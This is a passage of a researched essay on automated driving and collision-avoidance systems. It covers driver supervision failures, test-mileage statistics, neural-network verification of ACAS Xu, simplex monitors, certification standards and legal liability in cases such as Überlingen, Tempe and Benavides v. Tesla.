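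Making drivers look at the road only partly solves the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers hit it even though they were looking at it, so a camera that checks drivers' eyes would not have detected a problem. Many said they had expected the car to respond to the obstacle.

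Drivers also need time to take over. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, though averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20. At 65 mph a car travels about 79 metres in 2.7 seconds and needs another 60 to stop. In most of these experiments drivers took over in response to an alert, but in Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Without an alert, a supervisor may notice the problem and react faster, because there is no alarm to interpret, or may not react at all.

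### Do supervised systems prevent crashes?

If continuous steering made driving safer, one would expect fewer crashes in which a car leaves the road. In the PARTS data, cars with lane warnings and brief steering corrections had 5% fewer of these crashes, and cars that could also centre themselves in the lane had 4% fewer. Aukema and colleagues had earlier found reductions of 8% and 9%. Adding lane centring made no detectable difference in either study. The data can't show whether drivers were using it, and lane centring is most useful on motorways, where leaving the road is not the main danger. IIHS reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after studying BMW and Nissan systems, and described partial automation as a convenience rather than a safety feature.

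Manufacturers often compare crashes per mile with their system on and off, but without adjustment this is misleading because drivers choose when to use the system. *Driving with Influence* (2026) notes that supervised systems have largely operated on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. A driver may also take over just before a crash, so the result depends on whether the manufacturer counts crashes that happen a few seconds after the system is switched off. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has problems too, but its cars have no driver to take over for the difficult parts of a journey.

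The most detailed official findings concern Tesla. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's motorway system, after examining 956 crashes. Autopilot appeared to be relevant in 467 of them. In 211 of those 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible before 109 of the crashes. In 59 of these, it was visible for five seconds or more, longer than the 3.1 seconds a driver needs to react and stop from 50 mph. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to play a part.

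It concluded that Autopilot left drivers little to do without doing enough to keep them engaged, and that drivers expected more of the system than it could do. These crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate because there is no comparable count of the crashes drivers avoided. They do show that drivers repeatedly failed as the backup when they had enough time to respond.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars to add stronger reminders and checks on driver attention. NHTSA opened a new inquiry the following April into whether the update had worked, after cars that had it continued to crash. It has also investigated Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets. An inquiry opened in October 2024 followed four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another, opened in October 2025, covered about 2.9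 million cars and followed 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. Those reports do not establish a defect, but a driver has very little time to correct a car that unexpectedly enters a junction on red.

### Two kinds of backup

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) backs up a person who is driving. It can catch many of the driver's lapses because its own failures have little to do with them. In supervised automation, the driver backs up the system, and the system's reliability affects how well the driver watches. If the driver misses a mistake, the car's AEB may not help much either, because it often uses the same sensors as the system that made the mistake.

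Suppose, for illustration, that a driver fails to deal with one hazard in 1,000 and that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents a crash in half of those cases. One hazard in 2,000 then leads to a crash. If an automated car misses one hazard in 100, often enough that its driver stays fairly alert and catches two thirds of its mistakes, one hazard in 300 leads to a crash, a much higher rate than for driving with AEB. If the car improves until it misses only one hazard in 10,000, and its driver relaxes and catches just a third of its mistakes, one hazard in 15,000 leads to a crash. Supervising the car is then much safer than driving with AEB, even though the driver catches a smaller share of its mistakes than before.

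If the driver is that relaxed, supervising is safer than driving with automatic emergency braking only when the automated car misses fewer than about one hazard in 1,300. A car that misses more than that can make its driver less safe, even if it seems reliable. Crash data strongly support letting a car brake when its driver does not, but no published figures show that any supervised system is reliable enough to make watching it safer than driving.

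## How to show that machine perception is reliable enough

To publish such figures, a manufacturer would have to measure how often its car fails to detect something. TCAS II's engineers had an easier task, because the other aircraft's transponder reports its identity and altitude. The data TCAS II uses contain only a few kinds of error, which engineers can measure and include in a simulation. For example, the altitude comes in rounded steps, and the measured bearing can stay wrong in the same direction for several seconds.

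A camera receives only light, so a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, has to infer from the pixels whether something is there, what it is and how far away it is. The network may fail in low sun, with a dirty lens, or in a combination of conditions that nobody listed. Katz and colleagues note that in aviation, the cameras, infrared sensors and radars that could detect gliders without transponders can also be difficult to model.

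Accuracy on single images is a poor guide to how often a car will fail to detect a pedestrian in time. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the car takes ten images before it has to brake. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the pedestrian in all ten images once in 10 billion approaches. But if glare hides the pedestrian throughout one approach in ten, and the network makes no other misses, the car fails once in ten approaches, even though the error rate per image is still 10%.

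### How many miles would be enough

Road testing includes whatever conditions the road produces, listed or not. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how much of it a driverless car would need. If the chance of a death is $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs a death-free record so long that a car with rate $p$ would achieve it only 5% of the time:

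$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

After $n$ miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate is about $3/n$ per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

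NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. However, the 2025 figure is the better benchmark because the first quarter usually has a lower rate than the full year (1.03 against 1.15 in 2015, for example).

Waymo's taxis had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, but that distance is enough only if nobody died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 431 million miles, and with three to about 705 million. The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. If a company updates its software along the way, each version has been tested over only part of the distance.

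Even a car five times safer than human drivers would have only a 55% chance of passing the test by completing 272 million miles without a death. Smaller improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a car's death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. By their formula, an 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles.

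### Counting smaller events

Less serious events happen more often, so testers can estimate their rates sooner. The table applies the same formula to Kalra and Paddock's rates for human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Any crash, including estimated unreported ones | 382 | 0.8 million |

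In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes because seat belts and airbags will still stop many of them from becoming fatal when the car drives itself. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison with human driving holds only under "the same range and frequency of conditions".

It also requires crashes to be about equally deadly whether a human or a machine is driving. Human drivers have roughly one death for every 174 reported crashes. A machine with 80% fewer crashes would still cause more deaths than human drivers if one in 30 of its crashes were fatal. This example is extreme, but after Cruise's crash in San Francisco, assuming equal severity would be unwise.

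Simulation can cover 275 million miles without endangering anyone. But its results apply to real roads only if the network makes the same mistakes on artificial images as on real ones, and if engineers have included the conditions that matter. Stress testing is an efficient way to search for failures, but only those that can occur in the simulation. Engineers can partly check the simulation by recreating recorded real scenes in it. If the network misses different pedestrians in the recreated scenes than in the recordings, the simulated miles are weak evidence of its reliability.

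Near misses are another substitute. If the probability that a near miss becomes a collision is known, then

$$\text{collision rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{near miss})$$

Aviation counts near mid-air collisions (NMACs) to estimate the risk of collision. This method assumes that near misses and collisions have the same causes and differ only by chance. That is reasonable for a car that detects a cyclist but leaves too little room. But a car that never detects the cyclist does not brake or swerve, so its log may show no sign of a near miss. Near-miss counts are therefore least reliable for failures of perception, unless a separate sensor or a person records the near misses.

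### The ACAS Xu networks

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a chosen range, however rare. Researchers developed much of the method for proving such results about neural networks by working on a collision-avoidance system. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw calculation behind ACAS X's advice fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out ACAS Xu's horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded two gigabytes, while a recent airliner's flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

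Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the table. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The networks need less memory than the table, but a network that copies the table well on average may still give terrible advice for some inputs.

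In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three others published Reluplex, a solver that can prove properties of deep neural networks. They proved, among other properties, that a collision-avoidance network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at about 570 knots or more. The proof succeeded for all 42 networks they tried.

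The proof is possible because each unit in the network does something simple. It adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if that is positive, or zero if it is not. Once a verifier knows which units are passing on zero, the whole network reduces to ordinary linear formulas. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, about $10^{90}$, so a verifier cannot try them all. A typical one works as follows:

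1. It turns the property round and looks for an input that breaks it, here one for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
2. It calculates the widest range that each unit's output could have, layer by layer. If even these generous ranges rule out a violation, it has proved the property.
3. Otherwise it tries particular inputs, moving towards those that come closest to a violation. If one breaks the property, it reports that input as a counterexample.
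4. If it has neither a proof nor a counterexample, it splits the problem in two, for example by halving the range of one input, and repeats the steps on each part.

Take a toy network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2, and suppose the output must never exceed 1.5:

$$y=\max(0,\,x-1)+\max(0,\,1-x)$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the first estimate gives only $y \le 2$, which is too loose to be useful. If we split at $x=1$, the first term is zero below 1 and the second is zero above 1, so $y$ never exceeds 1 on either side.

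Not every tool provides a proof. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) tested a tool of the same name on these networks. The tool samples inputs and uses a local search to estimate the highest and lowest outputs. This search can miss the true extremes, so the tool may report that a property holds when it doesn't.

### Verification results from 2025 and 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The networks are research prototypes, but the counterexamples confirm that a network that imitates the lookup table well can still break rules that researchers thought reasonable.

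The verifiers can be wrong too. The organisers penalised one early tool in 46 of the 186 checks, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Rounding causes subtler problems, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Near a boundary, the network's actual output can therefore differ from what was proved.

One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens such proofs and tests the method on networks including ACAS Xu's. The competition's organisers want to require proofs eventually. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. When violations are rare, these limits are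 more useful than knowing only that the network can break the property, but they depend on how likely the researchers assume each input to be.

None of these proofs covers the sensors. If the radar puts the other aircraft 20 degrees from its true bearing, the network may give advice that is provably right for the reported position but wrong for the actual one. Most of the proofs also cover only a single moment, whereas an encounter includes later advice, the response to it and the other aircraft's movements. Researchers have proved some properties of whole encounters for simplified systems, under assumptions about how the aircraft move.

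Networks that process camera images are harder to verify because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian, whereas an engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few limits on distance and angle. Verifiers usually check only that small changes to the pixels of one photograph never change the network's answer. The competition's best tool settled only 38 of 60 such checks on image networks, though many of the checks were chosen because they were difficult. Even success on all 60 would not show that the original answers were correct or that the networks work in fog.

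### Storing the network's mistakes

The ACAS Xu network can at least be checked against correct answers, since it should agree with the table. Christensen and colleagues use this to build what they call a safety net. They run the network on every point in the table and store each point where it gives the wrong advice. In flight, a program checks the stored list first and runs the network only if the point is not there.

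They tested the idea on simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. The networks alone were right at 99.65% of points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, and the stored corrections raised both to 100%. The two systems took up about 5 and 223 megabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the table. The guarantee applies only at those points, so the network could still be wrong between them, where a real aircraft will nearly always be. An earlier, coarser version of the method did cover whole regions.

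No such list is possible for a camera, because nobody has a table of every image and its correct answer.

### A simple monitor that takes over

Engineers can also leave the complex component unproved and add a simple backup, such as full braking. In this design, called a simplex architecture, the complex software normally drives. A monitor checks whether the backup could still prevent a collision and switches to the backup before it would be too late.

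Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car at 6 m/s², and the complex software can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before allowing it another 0.1 seconds of control, the monitor assumes the worst:

1. The software accelerates for the whole interval. The car covers 1.5 metres and reaches 15.3 m/s.
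2. The monitor then orders full braking, and the car covers another 4.6 metres before the brakes act.
3. The car needs 19.5 metres more to stop.

The total is 25.6 metres. If the gap is larger, the software can keep control for another 0.1 seconds, because the backup will still work afterwards. If not, the monitor brakes immediately. Repeating the check preserves the guarantee, however badly the complex software behaves. The rule is short enough that engineers can completely verify it and the braking program.

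But the monitor needs perception too, because it has to measure the gap. If glare hides the obstacle until it is 20 metres away, the car still hits it at about 14 mph, even though the monitor brakes at once. If the sensors never detect the obstacle, the monitor does not brake.

A separate sensor with its own simple software helps if the two sensors fail in different conditions, as radar and cameras often do. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as such a monitor in Tempe if Uber had not disabled it. But if either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for the false detections of both. The method also needs a safe backup action. An aircraft cannot stop, and a climb or turn is safe only if the monitor has data on what is above or beside the aircraft.

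### Safety cases and hazards without a fault

No single test or proof is enough, so standards call for a structured argument. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case: a set of claims, the evidence for each, and the reasoning that connects them. A claim might be that the car detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop. The evidence can come from tests, simulation, analysis or service records. The standard lists many hazards the company has to address. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements after release that would reveal a false assumption.

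UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Its supporters consider this flexibility necessary for new technology. Critics of safety cases object that a company arguing for its own product tends to look for evidence that the product is safe. They can point to the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

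ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. Under the standard, manufacturers should identify conditions that trigger such errors, test them, and then search for unknown ones through varied simulation and long road tests. The result is acceptable if the manufacturer can argue that the remaining risk is below a justified target.

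It is hard to estimate how many dangerous conditions testing has missed. Suppose there are 1,000 different ones, and each occurs once in a million miles on average. After a million miles of testing, the car will have met about 632 of them. Even if engineers fix all of those, the car will still meet one of the remaining 368 about once every 2,700 miles. A long list of solved problems is therefore poor evidence that few remain. The rate at which testing still finds new ones is more informative.

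### Aviation's guidance on machine learning

Aviation regulators usually expect engineers to trace software back to written requirements. This is hard to do for a trained network, because its behaviour comes from data. Testing alone cannot replace this tracing, because it would take too long. Airliner designers typically work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 40 years of all the world's jet flying.

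In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants should define what the system is for and where it may operate, and show that their data represent those conditions. They should also test how well the network handles new and disturbed inputs, including abnormal and extreme cases, and monitor it in service. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, which is consistent with people's poor record as monitors.

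Much of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a planned second proposal that would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to operations with no human present, and comments closed in August.

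The FAA has moved more case by case, learning from the systems that companies submit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* lists using existing aviation processes as one of the agency's seven guiding principles. Christensen and colleagues say this has worked for some less critical functions, such as a network that reads runway signs, but they consider the standard methods insufficient where a failure would be more serious. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

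Above all, developers lack an agreed method. EASA asks for representative data and robust performance but does not prescribe the tools to demonstrate them, so two companies could offer very different evidence for the same objective. A joint European and American standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, should help. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) listed June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

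Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used, and recommended rules that change as evidence arrives. A regulator could start with a small fleet, compare its crashes and injuries with those of human drivers after a few million miles, and allow more cars only if the results were good. Comparing deaths would still take hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part in the test.

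## Who answers for a collision

If an automated vehicle hurts one of those people, someone has to pay for the injury, and someone may face prosecution. Responsibility could fall on whoever has formal authority under the rules, such as the pilot in command, the ship's master or the driver. This is clear in advance, but it can punish someone who could not have prevented the collision. Responsibility could instead fall on whoever had actual control in the last seconds, which seems fairer, but nobody has that control when a driverless taxi hits someone. Or it could fall on those who had the power to prevent the failure, including the managers who decided the staffing and the engineers who wrote the braking rules. Usually many people had some of that power, and each can blame the others.

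### The nearest operator

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator even if that person had little control. She compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator, she writes, takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency cooling pumps. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. News reports focused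 on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its specification, which leaves the pilot as the only "component" that could have malfunctioned. By the same reasoning, a supervised car that handed control back to a distracted driver would count as working correctly.

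She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few chosen accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer got the blame, but by the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had already spent months on inquiries and found the software error. This suggests that operators are most exposed to blame soon after an accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

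The main reply to Elish is that operators who no longer answer for collisions will take less care. This is convincing for deliberate choices, such as looking at a phone or switching off an alarm, but much less so for lapses of attention, because the threat of prison is unlikely to make people better at monitoring.

Sharing the blame can also make a company less careful. Suppose a safety feature costs $60 per car and prevents an average of $100 of injuries per car, which makes it worth fitting. A manufacturer that expects to pay only a third of the damages would save about $33 in damages by fitting it, so it has a financial reason to leave the feature out.

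### Überlingen in court

A man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision blamed Peter Nielsen, the controller on duty, and stabbed him to death at Nielsen's home early in 2004, before investigators had published their report. The courts took far longer and mostly held others responsible.

| Court | Decision |
|---|---|
| Konstanz, Germany, 2006 | The German state must compensate the Tupolev's airline. |
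| Bülach, Switzerland, 2007 | Three managers and a project leader at the control service are guilty of negligent homicide. |
| Konstanz, 2008 | The Tupolev's pilot does not share the blame, as the control service's insurer had claimed. |
| Barcelona, trial, 2010 | The control service is 60% responsible, the pilot 20% and the makers of TCAS 20%. |
| Barcelona, appeal, 2012 | The makers of TCAS are solely responsible. |
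| Spanish Supreme Court, 2015 | The makers and the control service share responsibility. |

Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that a court convicted four of eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control service, and acquitted the rest. Three managers received suspended sentences of 12 months, and the project leader who oversaw the maintenance that night was fined 13,500 francs. The court found that a second controller on duty could have prevented the collision, and that the managers had tolerated having only one even though they knew the repairs would make his work harder. According to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*, the managers had blamed the controllers, but the judge did not accept the excuse that someone else could have prevented the disaster. He judged the defendants by whether they could have prevented it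 themselves.

The court in Konstanz relied on formal authority instead. Germany had left this airspace to Skyguide, but the court held that the task of securing it "has never been effectively transferred to Switzerland" (quoted in Business Recorder), so Germany was liable even though Skyguide ran the control room. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* reports that the airline wanted €2.6 million from Germany, and that DHL, which operated the Boeing, was suing with 19 insurers for another €36 million. Expatica's *German court rejects airline blame in 2002 crash* (2008) covers the later claim by Skyguide's insurer.

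### The makers of TCAS

Relatives of 30 of the passengers sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the TCAS units, in Barcelona. The companies argued that TCAS had created no danger and had, at worst, failed to remove one that controllers and pilots had created. Any maker of collision-avoidance equipment might use this argument, but the Tribunal Supremo rejected it in the final judgment, *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015). The judges compared TCAS to an airbag or a seat belt. They reasoned that if people buy a product to prevent harm and a defect stops it from doing so, the maker is liable for that harm. By the same logic, a car maker could be liable if a defect stopped its emergency braking from working.

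The families alleged three kinds of defect:

- Information. The makers' manual did not tell pilots firmly enough to follow a resolution advisory (RA) over a controller's instruction. The court held that a manual has to cover other people's foreseeable mistakes as well as correct use, and upheld this claim.
- Manufacturing. The appeal court had found that the conditions for reversing the RAs were met and that the equipment failed to reverse them. The Supreme Court let this finding stand.
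- Design. The court rejected this claim. The makers had to build the version that the FAA had approved and could not sell the corrected logic until April 2009.

The manufacturing finding is hard to reconcile with the German investigators' report, which concluded that the aircraft were too close in height for the system's rules to allow a reversal. If the investigators were right, the units worked as designed and the fault was in the design, for which the court had excused the makers. The FAA was not a defendant, and American law generally protects its certification decisions from claims for damages, so no one was held liable for the design.

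The court also declined to blame the Tupolev's crew, partly because the manual was unclear and partly because the controller had sounded as if he had the situation in hand.

How much each company paid depended on its home state. Arizona law let ACSS pass part of the blame to someone who was not being sued, but New Jersey law, as the experts in the case described it, did not let Honeywell do the same. The appeal court had set compensation at $3 million for a typical victim, half from each company. The Supreme Court kept Honeywell's share at $1.5 million, though many families had already settled with Honeywell, and cut ACSS's to $750,000.

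### When the controller's duty stops

Under ICAO's procedures, a controller is normally responsible for keeping aircraft separated. When an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow a resolution advisory, or its pilot reports one, the controller stops being responsible only for separation between that aircraft and any others the manoeuvre affects. Once the pilot has reported the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

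Responsibility returns to the controller in one of two ways, each of which lets both sides know that it has returned. The crew can report that they are back on their clearance, and the controller acknowledges this. Or they can report that they are returning to it, and the controller gives them a new clearance, which they acknowledge.

Responsibility can lapse without the controller knowing. Under these rules, the controller at Überlingen stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft at 21:34:58, when the Boeing began to follow its RA. Five seconds later he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. He broke no rule, since neither crew had reported an RA. The rules would not excuse his earlier failure to separate the aircraft, but they would make it unfair to blame him for contradicting an RA he had no way of seeing.

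### The Uber operator's plea

The death in Tempe fits Elish's pattern better than Überlingen does. She recounts that within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the operator. In March 2019 prosecutors announced they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family.

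Vasquez chose to look away from the road so often, and the law can reasonably punish that choice. But Uber had also made choices, including removing the second operator and disabling the Volvo's own emergency braking. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury compared her share of the fault with the company's.

### The *Benavides* verdict

A Florida jury made such a comparison in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

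In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the families.

Tesla appealed. According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief with the federal appeals court in July 2026. They asked the judges to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and Tesla's total from $243 million to about $172 million.

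The punitive damages change Tesla's incentives considerably, raising what it would pay from a third of the harm the jury found to 1.9 times that harm, or 1.3 times under the proposed limit. Making a company pay more than the full harm can be justified if many similar crashes never reach a court, but one jury's view of one crash is a limited basis for doing so.

### Britain's authorised companies

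The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. The government will authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, must agree to answer for how the car drives.

While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, or "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding and dangerous driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must be fit to drive. If the car asks them to take over, the immunity lasts until the handover period ends. A service with no user-in-charge on board needs a licensed operator.

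Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation, but a court would not convict it of dangerous driving, because the driver's offences do not simply transfer to the company. Companies and their managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

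The safety principles must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. The act became law in May 2024, but most of it still needs detailed regulations. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. It does not cover supervised systems like Autopilot, whose drivers remain fully responsible.

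### Germany, the American states and the European Union

German law focuses on compensating the victim. A vehicle's registered keeper must carry insurance and is liable for injuries whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. The keeper's insurer can dispute that with the manufacturer afterwards. In 2017 legislators doubled the maximum payment for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident when an automated system is driving. A 2021 law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" can shut them down or approve a manoeuvre remotely.

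American states differ on who counts as the driver. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system is the operator under traffic law. In Florida, the system itself is the operator. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These rules mainly settle who receives the ticket, but injured people still have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

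The European Union's new product liability directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including later updates, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even without negligence. If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proving it excessively difficult.

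The directive would have changed only part of the Spanish judgment. Under it, a maker cannot reduce what it owes a victim because someone else also made a mistake, so ACSS would have had to pay its full share and then pursue Skyguide. But the directive keeps the defence for defects that result from legal requirements. A maker of TCAS could still escape liability for a design that regulators had imposed.

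### Who would pay under each position

If the operator decides, the operator is the obvious person to punish, and the employer or insurer usually pays. In February 2026 a London jury convicted the *Solong*'s captain of manslaughter over the death of one of his crew. Responsibility is clear under this arrangement, but managers who leave one tired person on watch may escape punishment unless prosecutors pursue them too, as they did in Switzerland.

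Pilots who must obey the machine should risk punishment only when they disobey it. If its advice is wrong, the airline compensates its passengers under international rules that mostly don't require passengers to prove fault, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may reply that it built what the regulator approved. Probably nobody would be punished, and victims would have little power to make regulators correct the advice quickly.

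Blame is hardest to assign when the machine acts and the operator can override it. The manufacturer should pay for a wrong manoeuvre, but its lawyers will ask why the operator did not cancel it. The operator's share of the blame should depend on how much time they had. An F-16 pilot has less than a second before Auto GCAS acts, too little to fulfil a duty to correct it. Many of the Tesla drivers in NHTSA's investigation had five seconds or more to see the hazard, which is enough to hold them partly responsible, but a company that could foresee their inattention is responsible too.

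If the machine acts alone, the company that runs or built it has to pay, because there is no one else. Punishment is harder, since a company cannot go to prison and perhaps no employee made a decision bad enough to be a crime. Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, but it was for giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. The criminal penalties in the British act are also mainly for concealment, which is easier to prove than a culpable mistake in millions of lines of code.

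### The records a court would need

Assigning responsibility for a collision depends on knowing what the machine detected, what it did and when it prompted the operator to take over, and the company often holds that information. The Washington Post reported that in the *Benavides* case, Tesla said it could not find key data from the crash, but an expert working for the families recovered it from the car. Without such data, a jury may have to rely mostly on the driver's account. German law requires automated cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system prompts the driver to take over.

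Independent investigators can examine the whole chain of causes, including the actions of people whom nobody has sued. They usually do so without assigning blame, so that witnesses will talk. The British act provides for such inspectors for self-driving vehicles. US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This protection may leave a court with less expert help in reaching its own technical conclusions. But without it, people would probably report less, as airlines' reluctance to share flight data suggests.

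The needs of courts and investigators conflict less over machine recordings than over people's accounts. A pilot may keep quiet for fear of prosecution, but a car's computer records the same data whoever will read it. Courts and investigators could therefore both have the recordings, while the law protected what operators say voluntarily. The recordings also have to start early enough to cover a system that returns control to the driver just before impact. NHTSA's reporting order addresses this by covering serious crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.
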